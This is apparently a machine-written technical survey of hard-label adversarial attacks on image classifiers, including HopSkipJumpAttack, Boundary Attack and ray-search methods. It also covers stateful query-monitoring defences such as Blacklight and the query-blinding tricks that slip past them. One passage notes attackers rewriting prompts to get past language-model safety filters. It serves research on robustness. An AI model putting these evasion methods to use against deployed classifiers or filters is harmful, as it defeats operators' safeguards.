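# Decision-Based Adaptive Attacks and Defences in Adversarial Markov Games

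## Classifiers that answer with a label, and the attackers who query them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Companies sell access to classifiers over the internet. A customer uploads a picture, and the service returns a label such as "cat" or "dog". Researchers have known since 2013 that small, deliberate changes to a picture can make the label wrong. Since 2017 they have also known that an outsider can find such changes for large classifiers just by uploading altered pictures and reading the labels that come back. This is called a decision-based, or hard-label, attack. Operators have responded by storing past queries and searching them for traces of an attack. Attackers have changed their queries to leave fewer traces, and some researchers now study the contest as a game between two players who adjust to each other.

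### Adversarial examples and the decision boundary

A service that returns only "cat" or "dog" illustrates how the attacks work. Its classifier receives each picture as a list of numbers. A photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour images, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into a "cat" region and a "dog" region, which meet at a surface called the decision boundary. If someone gradually blends a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog, the label changes where the blend crosses that boundary.

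Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that the boundary between labels usually runs very close to even a clear photograph. For every network and every picture they tried, they could compute a barely visible change that made the label wrong, and they named the altered pictures adversarial examples. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%. The wrong label can also be unrelated to the right one. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that recognises a tiger cat but returns "bus" after a slight change to the pixels.

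To measure how much a picture has changed, most of this research uses the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two points. For an original $x$ and an altered picture $x'$ it is

$$\|x'-x\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}.$$

An attack succeeds if it ends with a wrong label and a distance below some threshold, and the attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed. Researchers choose the threshold, and their choices vary a good deal. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) sets it at 3. (The paper first appeared in December 2023 as *Adversarial Markov Games* and took its present title in May 2025.) Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, a distance of 3 shifts each colour value by about 14 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A common benchmark for hardened classifiers uses 0.5, or a little over 2 steps. Success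 rates measured at these two thresholds cannot be compared with each other.

Attacks also differ in what they aim for. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, and a targeted attack needs one label that the attacker has picked in advance. With only "cat" and "dog" on offer the two coincide, but if the service also knew "rabbit", an attacker who insisted on "rabbit" would usually have to change the picture more than one who would take either. Write $C(x)$ for the label that the service returns, and suppose that it labels the original correctly. The untargeted attacker's problem is then

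$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x')\neq C(x).$$

For a targeted attack, the condition becomes $C(x')=t$, where $t$ is the chosen label. The attacker has both images and can compute the distance between them without querying the service. Each check of the condition takes one query.

### What the attacker can observe

The difficulty of an attack depends on how much of the classifier the attacker can see. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient, which gives in one calculation whether raising each of the picture's 3,072 numbers makes "cat" more or less likely, and by how much. With score access, the attacker sees only outputs such as "cat 0.83, dog 0.17". If a small alteration lowers the cat score to 0.82, it helped,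 and the attacker can estimate the gradient from enough of these comparisons. With label-only access, the classifier returns "cat" both before and after the alteration, so the comparison reveals nothing unless the picture is already close enough to the decision boundary for a small alteration to change the label. For this reason, decision-based attacks operate mostly near that boundary.

Label-only access is also usual outside the laboratory. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, write that commercial services deliberately withhold confidence scores because of privacy rules and the limited resources of mobile devices. Hiding the scores makes an attack harder, but Brendel and colleagues pointed out that labels are harder to defend than scores or gradients. An operator can add noise to the scores or build the network so that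 its gradients are useless, and customers will hardly notice. But the operator still has to return a label that is right nearly all the time, or customers won't pay for it.

Attackers can also use a transfer attack, which needs few or no queries to the target. They train a substitute classifier, use their full access to it to build adversarial examples, and submit those to the target. This can work because, as Szegedy and colleagues observed, examples made for one network often fool another. A transfer attack needs suitable training data and a substitute that resembles the target, while a decision-based attack needs neither.

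A decision-based attack needs queries, and the query budget is the number an attacker may submit in one attack. Operators charge per query and cap the rate. When Chen and colleagues wrote, Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 5,000 queries, the largest budget in the experiments of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, take less than three minutes. Such a cap barely slows an attacker who wants to alter one picture, though it hinders one who wants to alter a hundred thousand.

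These attacks concern operators whose classifiers control access to something strangers want. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) consider paid prediction services such as Clarifai, Amazon Rekognition and number-plate readers, where anyone can open an account and send queries. One of the defences they tested protects a malware classifier for industrial devices, where the attacker's program has no appearance to preserve but must still run. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes a related problem with content filters, in which attackers rewrite a prompt to a language model after each refusal while the safety filter in front of the model keeps no record of earlier attempts. Two such attacks defeated both of the fixed defences in its tests.

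### Adversarial training and the frozen classifier

The obvious remedy is to show the classifier adversarial examples while it is still learning. Szegedy and colleagues already tried mixing them into the training data, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a method fast enough to generate them as training went along. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

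$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the classifier's weights, $y$ the correct label of picture $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the training pictures. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. For each photograph of a cat, the inner step searches for the change $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that pushes the classifier furthest towards "dog". The outer step then adjusts the weights so that the classifier returns "cat" even for that altered picture. Training repeats these two steps many times.

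If the inner step always found the worst change and the outer step brought the loss close to zero, no change of size $\varepsilon$ or less could fool the classifier. Neither step gets that far in practice. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 hardened classifiers from a public leaderboard. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly and 75.28% under attacks that may shift each number by up to 8 of 255 steps. This is a large improvement on 2017, but for roughly 18 pictures in every hundred, the classifier labels the original correctly and a standard set of attacks still finds a change that fools it. Hardening also lowers clean accuracy, the share of ordinary pictures labelled correctly. On this test, Bunzel puts hardened classifiers about 7.6 points below ordinary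 networks of the same or similar design, on average. Larger networks and more data improve robustness up to a point. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some altered pictures fool people as well.

The weak pictures that remain would matter less if the classifier kept changing. Operators normally freeze it once they have tested it, because retraining could introduce new faults, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues build their analysis on this practice. The boundary therefore stays the same while an attacker maps it. The attacker can make thousands of queries on a single photograph, whereas adversarial training typically uses between 1 and 50 steps to produce each adversarial example. Putting decision-based attacks into the training loop would close that gap in principle, but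 each example would then take orders of magnitude more steps to produce.

This is the argument for an active defence, which changes how the service answers without changing the classifier. The service might refuse a suspicious query (rejection) or return a deliberately wrong label (misdirection). A stateful defence decides which queries are suspicious by comparing each new query with those it has stored.

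### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Researchers test defences with "adaptive" attacks, a term that now has two meanings. The older one concerns what the attacker knows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, with full knowledge of it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues showed that the results depend heavily on how well the attack is designed. They reduced the accuracy of thirteen published defences to well below the published figures, although nearly all had already come through an adaptive evaluation by their own authors. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that a person has to study each defence and tune the attack to it.

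Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call such attacks adapted and borrow a second sense of "adaptive" from control engineering. A self-adaptive attack adjusts its own settings while it runs, according to the responses it gets. Suppose the cat-and-dog service rejects any query that closely resembles an earlier one. An attacker who knows this might rotate each picture slightly before sending it, which makes the attack adapted. The attacker still has to choose how far and how often to rotate, because the service will recognise the queries if they rotate too little, and the labels will stop being useful for learning about the original picture if they rotate too much. A program that finds the right amount by trial against the live service is self-adaptive. A defence can be self-adaptive too, for instance by adjusting how close a match has to be before it acts.

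The second sense does not contradict the conclusion about automation. For Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, a person still has to devise the adjustable parameters, which they think cannot be automated for now, and a learning algorithm only sets the values. They object that earlier evaluations set these values by hand and kept them fixed, so a defence could look strong only because the attack was badly tuned.

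### Policies, rewards and games

Choosing the settings well is a sequential decision problem, and most of its vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. A policy is a rule a player uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The attacker's policy uses the labels received so far to choose the next picture to send, and the operator's policy uses the incoming picture and the stored queries to decide whether to answer honestly. A reward is a number that a player tries to maximise over time. The attacker might earn reward for each reduction in distance from the original cat, and the operator for each attack query caught, with a penalty for each honest customer caught by mistake.

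A Markov decision process describes a single player choosing actions. It has a set of states, the actions available, a reward for each move, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If the cat-and-dog service always answers by the same rule, the attacker faces such a process. The state includes the best altered picture so far and the number of queries left, and the action is the next query. A service that stores queries complicates this, because the store is part of the state and the attacker cannot see it.

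A Markov game extends a Markov decision process to several players, each with their own actions and rewards. The next state depends on the current state and the players' actions. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss, as when the attacker wins a point for each attack query that gets an honest answer and the operator loses that point. It is no longer exactly zero-sum once honest customers are counted, because the operator loses when the service rejects a legitimate query but the attacker gains nothing.

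A best response is the policy that does best against an opponent's fixed policy. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. The two can differ greatly. Suppose the operator can run only one of two checks during an attack, one for near-identical queries and one for rotated copies. If the operator runs the wrong check, a plain attack succeeds 80% of the time. A rotated attack succeeds only 40% of the time, because rotation makes the labels less informative. Either attack fails against the right check.

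If the operator always checks for near-identical queries, the attacker's best response is to rotate them, and 40% of attacks succeed. The operator's best response is then to check for rotated copies, but the attacker can return to plain queries and succeed 80% of the time. The operator then does best to switch back, so the cycle repeats. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The operator checks for near-identical queries two-thirds of the time, the attacker sends plain queries one-third of the time, and about 27% of attacks succeed. That rate stays the same if only one side changes its strategy.

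Tsingenopoulos and colleagues treat the opponent as a fixed part of the environment, so their theory finds best responses to that opponent. A defence that is a best response to one attacker may do badly against the next, as the operator in the example finds out after switching to the check for rotated copies.

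## How HopSkipJumpAttack finds a decision boundary from labels alone

In December 2017, Brendel and colleagues published the Boundary Attack, the first decision-based attack that worked on large image classifiers. It starts with a picture that already has the wrong label, even one that looks nothing like the original, and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Most earlier attacks started with the original and changed it until the label flipped. HopSkipJumpAttack, from 2019, works the same way as the Boundary Attack but gets more information from each label, so it needs far fewer queries. Researchers still compare new attacks with it, and some now get about as close to the original in 2,000 queries as HopSkipJumpAttack does in 10,000.

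### The Boundary Attack

To make the cat-and-dog service label a photograph of a cat "dog", an attacker first needs any picture that the service already labels "dog". For untargeted attacks, Brendel and colleagues filled a picture with random pixel values and redrew them until the label was wrong. For targeted attacks, they used a photograph from the target class.

In each round, the attacker then makes two small moves. The attacker first shifts the picture in a random direction, corrected to keep its distance from the original cat picture the same, and submits the result. If the label is still "dog", the attacker moves the picture slightly towards the original and submits it again. The attacker undoes any move that brings back the label "cat".

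The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. If the sideways moves are short enough for the boundary to look flat, about half of them should keep the wrong label. The attack shortens these moves when well under half keep it and lengthens them otherwise. The step towards the original usually has to shrink as the picture gets closer to it, and the attack stops when that step is almost zero.

The Boundary Attack's final pictures were about as close to the originals as those of the white-box attacks of the time. On ResNet-50, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs, its typical change was smaller than the Carlini & Wagner attack's and slightly larger than DeepFool's. But it used about 1.2 million queries per picture, while DeepFool ran the network 7 times and computed 37 gradients. An attacker who only wants a convincing picture can stop much earlier. In one targeted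 example, a picture that started as a Dalmatian looked like an ordinary tiger cat after about 10,000 queries, and the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

The Boundary Attack uses many of its queries on moves it rejects. When the model returns "cat" for a move, the attacker learns something about where the boundary lies, but the attack discards this information and draws a new random direction.

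### Binary search and the estimate of direction

Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJumpAttack to use those labels as well. It repeats three stages: finding the boundary, estimating which way it faces, and taking a step. Here $x$ is again the original picture, $x_t$ is the altered picture on the boundary in round $t$, and $d$ is the number of values in a picture. The function $\phi$ is $+1$ for a picture with the wrong label ("dog") and $-1$ for one with the right label ("cat").

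To find the boundary, the attacker submits an equal blend of the altered picture and the original. If the label is "dog", the boundary lies between the blend and the original. If it is "cat", the boundary lies between the blend and the altered picture. The attacker then blends the two pictures on either side of the boundary and repeats the test. Each query halves the remaining distance, so ten queries reduce a distance of 20 to $20/1{,}024$, or about 0.02.

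The attacker then draws $B$ random directions $u_1,\dots,u_B$ of length 1, adds a tiny multiple $\delta$ of each to $x_t$, and submits the results. These queries are probes: the attacker wants their labels and has no use for the pictures themselves. The estimate is

$$\widehat{\nabla S}=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)-\bar\phi\big)\,u_b ,$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average of the $B$ values of $\phi$. Directions that led further into "dog" count positively and directions that led back to "cat" count negatively. The sum therefore points roughly at a right angle to the boundary, away from "cat". A white-box attacker would get the same direction from the gradient. False labels from a defence would enter the sum with the wrong sign, an effect that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues analyse in their theorems.

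Subtracting $\bar\phi$ corrects for the picture not being exactly on the boundary. The binary search always stops slightly on the "dog" side, so more than half of the probes tend to return "dog". If 70 out of 100 do, $\bar\phi$ is 0.4. Without the subtraction, the estimate would include 0.4 times the sum of all the random directions, which is pure noise.

The probes have to be very short because the boundary curves. Chen and colleagues set $\delta$ to the current distance from the original divided by $d$. For a CIFAR-10 picture at a distance of 20, that is $20/3{,}072$, or 0.0065. Ten halvings are then too few, because they could leave the picture 0.02 from the boundary, where no probe could reach it and every label would be "dog". Random directions make this worse, because in 3,072 dimensions almost all of a probe's length runs parallel to the boundary and only about 0.0001 runs towards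 or away from it. Their stopping rule therefore requires 18 halvings, which leave a gap of less than 0.0001.

Such probes also require the service to accept arbitrary decimal pixel values. A probe of length 0.0065 spread over 3,072 values changes each by about 0.03 of a brightness step, but an ordinary image file stores only whole steps. If the service accepted only such files, rounding would remove nearly all of the difference between one probe and the next, so the attacker would need longer probes.

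### How many probes a good estimate needs

Chen and colleagues prove that as $\delta$ shrinks, the direction of the average estimate over all possible probes approaches the true direction. A real attack uses only a few hundred probes per round, so the following calculation, which is not theirs, gives the accuracy of an estimate from a finite batch when the boundary is flat and the picture lies exactly on it.

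Let $n$ be the true direction, with length 1. The label of a probe then depends only on whether $n\cdot u_b$ is positive or negative, and each term $\phi u_b$ in the sum has two parts. The part along $n$ has length $|n\cdot u_b|$. It never points backwards, and its average is

$$m\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}},$$

which is 0.0144 for $d=3{,}072$. The other part has a length close to 1 and points in a random direction at a right angle to $n$. Over $B$ probes these parts mostly cancel, and their average has a length of about $1/\sqrt{B}$. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction is therefore

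$$\cos\approx\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+1/B}}=\sqrt{\frac{2B}{2B+\pi d}} .$$

A cosine of 1 means a perfect estimate and 0 means a useless one. In 3,072 dimensions, 100 probes give a cosine of about 0.14 (an angle of 82 degrees), 1,000 give 0.41 (66 degrees) and 10,000 give 0.82 (35 degrees). For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, 1,000 probes give only 0.065.

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves a closely related formula for directions chosen at right angles to each other. In 3,072 dimensions, it gives 0.14 for 100 directions and 0.46 for 1,000, slightly better than independent draws, because no direction repeats what another has tested. At most 3,072 such directions exist, and using all of them still gives only about 0.80, because each label shows whether a direction leads towards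 or away from the boundary but not how strongly.

### The step, and what the theorem promises

The third stage moves the picture along the estimate, scaled to length 1 and written $v_t$. Together with the binary search that follows, the update is

$$x_{t+1}=\alpha_t x+(1-\alpha_t)\,(x_t+\xi_t v_t),\qquad \xi_t=\frac{\|x_t-x\|_2}{\sqrt{t}} .$$

The attacker halves the step $\xi_t$ until the moved picture has the wrong label. The next binary search finds $\alpha_t$, the share of the original to blend back in.

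The step takes the picture further from the original, but blending it back to the boundary then brings it closer than it was before the step. In an idealised example, the boundary is flat, its nearest point is at distance 1 from the original, and the altered picture lies on it at distance 10. A batch of 100 probes gives an estimate with a cosine of 0.14. A step of length 10 along this estimate takes the picture to a distance of about 14.2. The step also increases the picture's distance from the original, measured at a right angle to the boundary, from 1 to 2.4. Blending the picture back to the boundary therefore divides its total distance from the original by 2.4, from about 14.2 to 5.9.

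So even an estimate that is 82 degrees off can cut the distance by two-fifths, which is why it helps to take many rough steps. Chen and colleagues use $100\sqrt{t}$ probes in round $t$. In the same idealised example, five rounds with 838 probes in total bring the distance down to about 2.6, while a single round with 1,000 probes brings it to 2.8. At those batch sizes, 1,000 queries allow about five rounds and 5,000 allow about sixteen. Even the last of the sixteen has only 400 probes and an expected cosine of 0.28. A self-adaptive attack can learn to tune settings such as the batch size, probe length and step size.

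Chen and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem. Let $r_t$ be the cosine of the angle between $x_t-x$ and the true gradient. If the step is $\|x_t-x\|_2\,t^{-q}$ for some $q$ between ½ and 1, then for some constant $c$

$$0\le 1-r_t\le c\,t^{\,q-1}.$$

The right-hand side goes to zero, so in the end the line from the original to the altered picture meets the boundary at a right angle. Such a place is a stationary point, where a tiny move along the boundary doesn't noticeably shorten the distance. The nearest adversarial example is a stationary point, but if the boundary bulges towards the original in several places, the tip of each bulge is one too. The theorem doesn't determine which stationary point the attack will reach. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one picture, the runs ended in two clearly different places, at similar distances from it. Chen and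 colleagues suspect that their targeted attacks sometimes get stuck at a bad stationary point because they start from an arbitrary picture of the target class.

The theorem also assumes that the classifier has two labels and a smooth boundary, and that the attacker knows the true gradient. It doesn't cover how many queries an attacker needs when estimating the gradient from labels, as HopSkipJumpAttack does. The step size differs slightly too, since the attack divides by $\sqrt{t}$, which corresponds to $q=½$, and the theorem requires $q>½$. Because of these gaps, the case for HopSkipJumpAttack depends on experiments.

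### Results up to 2020

Chen and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. The table gives the median L2 distance from the original image after a fixed number of queries, for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Pictures and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
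| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJumpAttack got closer to the original image in 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did in 20,000. After 1,000 queries it reached a distance of 0.56, which shifts each colour value by less than 3 of 255 steps on average. Targeted attacks on ImageNet were much harder, and HopSkipJumpAttack was still improving on ImageNet when the experiment ended at 25,000 queries.

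HopSkipJumpAttack was also tested on hardened classifiers for handwritten digits, with a limit of 0.3 on the change to any single pixel. One classifier used defensive distillation, a training method that makes the gradient useless to a white-box attacker. HopSkipJumpAttack doesn't need that gradient, and it succeeded on 86% of pictures with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. Against adversarial training it succeeded on only 11% with 50,000 queries, though a white-box attack reached only 7.4%. Adversarial training had moved the boundary further from the pictures, which limits any attack, however well it finds the boundary.

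The main alternative in those years was to keep the simple random walk and choose its directions better. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, did this in their biased boundary attack, which later work calls BAGS. They changed the sideways moves of the Boundary Attack in three ways:

- They replaced independent noise in each pixel with smooth, cloud-like patterns (Perlin noise), because many defences filter out fine-grained noise.
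- They made larger changes where the altered picture still differed most from the original. If the background already matches, disturbing it only creates differences that the attacker has to remove later.
- They tilted the moves towards the gradient of a surrogate, the kind of substitute network that transfer attacks use. If the surrogate is a poor match, the attack slows down but still works, whereas a pure transfer attack would fail.

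The tests were targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures against Inception-v3, with 15,000 queries each and an L2 threshold of 25.89. The original Boundary Attack succeeded on 33% of the pictures. Smooth noise alone raised this to 57%, the mask alone to 44% and the surrogate alone to 38%. All three together reached 85%, with half of all the attacks succeeding within about 5,400 queries. A pure transfer attack reached 9%.

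In BAGS, every query tests a candidate that the attacker will keep if its label is right for the attack, so the attack can make progress from the first query. HopSkipJumpAttack uses most of its queries to probe points close to one image, and the distance falls only at the end of a round, after the whole batch of probes is complete. Later measurements on ImageNet are consistent with this difference. In untargeted attacks, BAGS was well ahead after 2,000 queries, the two were almost level at 6,000, and HopSkipJumpAttack was ahead from 8,000 on.

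### Ray search and surrogate models

Those measurements come from Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. Their attacks and those of Ma and colleagues belong to a family called ray search. Rays run out from the original cat image in every direction, and the attacker looks for the one on which the label first changes at the shortest distance.

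Finding the distance to the boundary along one ray takes a binary search, but checking whether a slightly tilted ray reaches the boundary sooner takes a single query. The attacker submits the picture at the same distance along the tilted ray. If the label is wrong, the tilted ray has already crossed the boundary. Sign-OPT, an attack from 2020, adds up the answers for many random tilts, much as HopSkipJumpAttack adds up its probes, and it has the same trouble in high dimensions.

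Ma and colleagues reduce that trouble with surrogates. The attacker uses a surrogate to compute which tilt of the current ray would shorten the distance fastest, without querying the target. Suppose that the surrogate's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the true one and that the attacker tests 200 directions in 3,072 dimensions. By their formulas, 200 random directions give an estimate with a cosine of 0.20. Replacing one of them with the surrogate's direction, at the same weight as each random direction, raises the cosine only to 0.21. Their main attack, Prior-OPT, uses a few extra queries to measure how much the surrogate's direction shortens the ray and weights it accordingly, which raises the cosine to about 0.36 in this example.

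Xu and colleagues added acceleration, a standard technique in optimisation. The attacker keeps a running record of past movement and estimates the next direction at a point slightly ahead of the current one. They call the plain version ARS-OPT and the version with surrogates PARS-OPT. They also tried drawing the random directions from smoother patterns with 9,408 values instead of the 268,203 in a 299-by-299 picture. With 1,000 probes, the flat-boundary formula then gives an expected cosine of 0.25 instead of 0.05, although the higher figure counts only the part of the true direction that smooth patterns can express.

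The table shows their mean L2 distances for 1,000 ImageNet pictures against the Inception-v4 network. "Two surrogates" means two other ImageNet networks.

| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 44.53 | 11.65 | 79.00 | 19.52 |
| BAGS, one surrogate | 28.44 | 14.19 | 56.28 | 22.63 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 65.20 | 16.28 |
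| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 65.53 | 12.69 |
| ARS-OPT, smooth patterns | 25.02 | 3.92 | 59.15 | 7.38 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 13.42 | 3.12 | 42.63 | 17.98 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 43.91 | 12.32 |

These distances are much larger than those Chen and colleagues reported for ImageNet. They are means, which a few difficult images can raise, and they come from a different network and larger images, so only comparisons within each table are safe.

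Surrogates make the biggest difference when queries are scarce. PARS-OPT, which uses them, got closer to the original input in 2,000 queries than HopSkipJumpAttack did in 10,000. Acceleration alone helped less. ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT, which has no acceleration, in untargeted attacks with 10,000 queries, but clearly better in long targeted attacks. The proof that acceleration helps applies to an idealised algorithm and a smooth, convex distance function, which a real classifier's boundary is not guaranteed to provide. In long targeted attacks, smooth patterns helped more than surrogates did.

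The gains from surrogates also depend on how well they match the target. Xu and colleagues attacked CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, with 10,000 queries and an L2 threshold of about 12. Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of pictures and ARS-OPT on 30.7%. PARS-OPT reached 65.8% with a conventional image network as its surrogate, 69.1% with one closer to CLIP's design, and 78.8% with both. An attacker targeting a specialised classifier may not have well-matched surrogates. In that case, BAGS and the attacks by Ma's and Xu's groups would lose some of their advantage.

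### Cheaper starting points

Two attacks from 2026 use no surrogates and instead improve how the search begins. Both limit the largest change to any single colour value (the L∞ limit), so they look for a pattern of plus and minus signs that mark whether to raise or lower each value. Their success rates are not comparable with the L2 results above.

The attack that Liu and colleagues published in January 2026 takes its first direction from the original picture. They observed that classifiers tend to be most sensitive to the levels of detail that vary most within an ordinary photograph, usually the coarser ones. The attacker therefore measures how much each level of detail varies across the picture, generates random noise that varies in the same proportions, and keeps only the sign of each noise value. These steps need no queries, but finding the boundary along the resulting direction does.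 On ResNet-50, the average L2 distance to the boundary was 28.9 along such a direction, compared with 49.4 for ordinary random noise and 55.2 for a random picture from another class. The largest change to any single value was 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.363 for random noise.

The attack then flips groups of signs and keeps each flip that brings the boundary closer. Earlier attacks grouped the signs by cutting the picture into equal pieces, which can put together values that should move in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues instead flip whole runs of identical signs. This reduces the number of units to test in an ImageNet picture from about 150,000 separate values to between 6,000 and 20,000 runs, depending on the settings.

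A targeted attack is harder to start because most directions never reach the target class. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often the direction given by the signs of the difference between the original and another picture reaches it. On ImageNet, the direction worked for 10.1% of pictures from the target class and 0.5% of other pictures. GuidedRay takes a picture of the target class, makes many variants by rotating, cropping, recolouring or adding noise, and tests the direction each variant gives with a single query. As soon as one works, the attack switches to flipping groups of signs.

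Yuan and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 pictures from each dataset. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-50 and a limit of 0.03 on the change to each pixel value (about 8 of 255 steps), GuidedRay succeeded on 31.3% of pictures within 1,000 queries and 81.0% within 5,000. HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 8.7% and 51.8% within the same numbers of queries. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with the same limit on changes, GuidedRay succeeded on 30.4% within 5,000 queries and HopSkipJumpAttack on 16.6%.

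On ImageNet, with a DenseNet-121 network, the rates were 40.2% and 35.5%, but the limit was 0.2, or 51 of 255 steps, which allows a far more visible change. Giving GuidedRay 30 pictures of the target class instead of one raised its rate to 77.4%.

Most of this progress disappears against adversarially trained classifiers. On one such CIFAR-10 classifier, with the same limit of 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images within 5,000 queries, and none of the four other attacks tested exceeded 1.3%.

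## How Blacklight detects an attack from its stored queries

A label-only attack has to submit long series of nearly identical images, which honest users rarely do. HopSkipJumpAttack, for example, sends its queries in batches of a hundred or more. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together than two randomly chosen photographs. An operator can therefore catch an attack in progress by storing queries and searching them for near-duplicates. This search doesn't detect a transfer attack, which may query the target only once.

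### The first detector

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the first defence of this kind. The defence stores each account's recent queries. For each new picture, it calculates the average distance to the 50 most similar stored pictures. If the average falls below a threshold, the operator bans the account.

Plain L2 distance would make this test easy to fool. If an attacker rotates a photograph slightly, nearly every colour value changes and the L2 distance becomes large, although a person still sees the same photograph. Storing whole pictures would also take up space and put customers' privacy at risk. The team therefore trained a neural network, the similarity encoder, to turn each picture into 256 numbers. In training, the encoder received pairs made of a photograph and a slightly altered copy, with encodings $e_i$ and $e_p$,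 and pairs of unrelated photographs, with encodings $e_j$ and $e_n$. It learned to minimise

$$\|e_i-e_p\|_2^2+\max\big(0,\;m^2-\|e_j-e_n\|_2^2\big).$$

The first term pulls a photograph and its altered copy together. The second pushes unrelated photographs apart until the distance between them is at least $m=\sqrt{10}$.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that submitting the whole CIFAR-10 training set in random order would falsely trigger the alarm on 0.1% of the pictures. They averaged over 50 neighbours because using more neighbours allows a looser threshold at the same false-positive rate, and the gain levels off at about 50. However, an account can send 50 pictures before the test can flag anything.

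In trials on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack always succeeded, after an average of 14,720 queries and 288 detections. NES, an attack that estimates a gradient from random samples around a picture, also always succeeded, after an average of 325,200 queries and 6,377 detections. Blacklight detected both attacks about once every 51 queries, so the operator banned nearly every account at the first opportunity. The defence didn't stop either attack, but it forced the attacker to use an average of at least 288 accounts for each adversarial example.

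### Query blinding

Chen, Carlini and Wagner then proposed query blinding as a way around their own defence. Instead of submitting a picture $x$, the attacker uses a blinding function to turn it into one or more disguised pictures and submits those. A revealing function then combines their labels into an estimate of the label of $x$. In the simplest case, the attacker rotates, crops or brightens the picture and assumes that the label stays the same. Adding 0.05 to every value of a CIFAR-10 picture hardly changes how it looks but moves it an L2 distance of 2.77.

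Most disguises failed to prevent detection. NES with random brightness changes succeeded on 55% of pictures, with 13,500 queries and 264 detections. That is still one detection per 51 queries, so the brightness changes did not hide the queries from the encoder. Larger brightness changes did no better, with 481 detections for each success. The high detection count is due to the encoder, because the same attack triggered only 60 detections when plain L2 distance replaced it.

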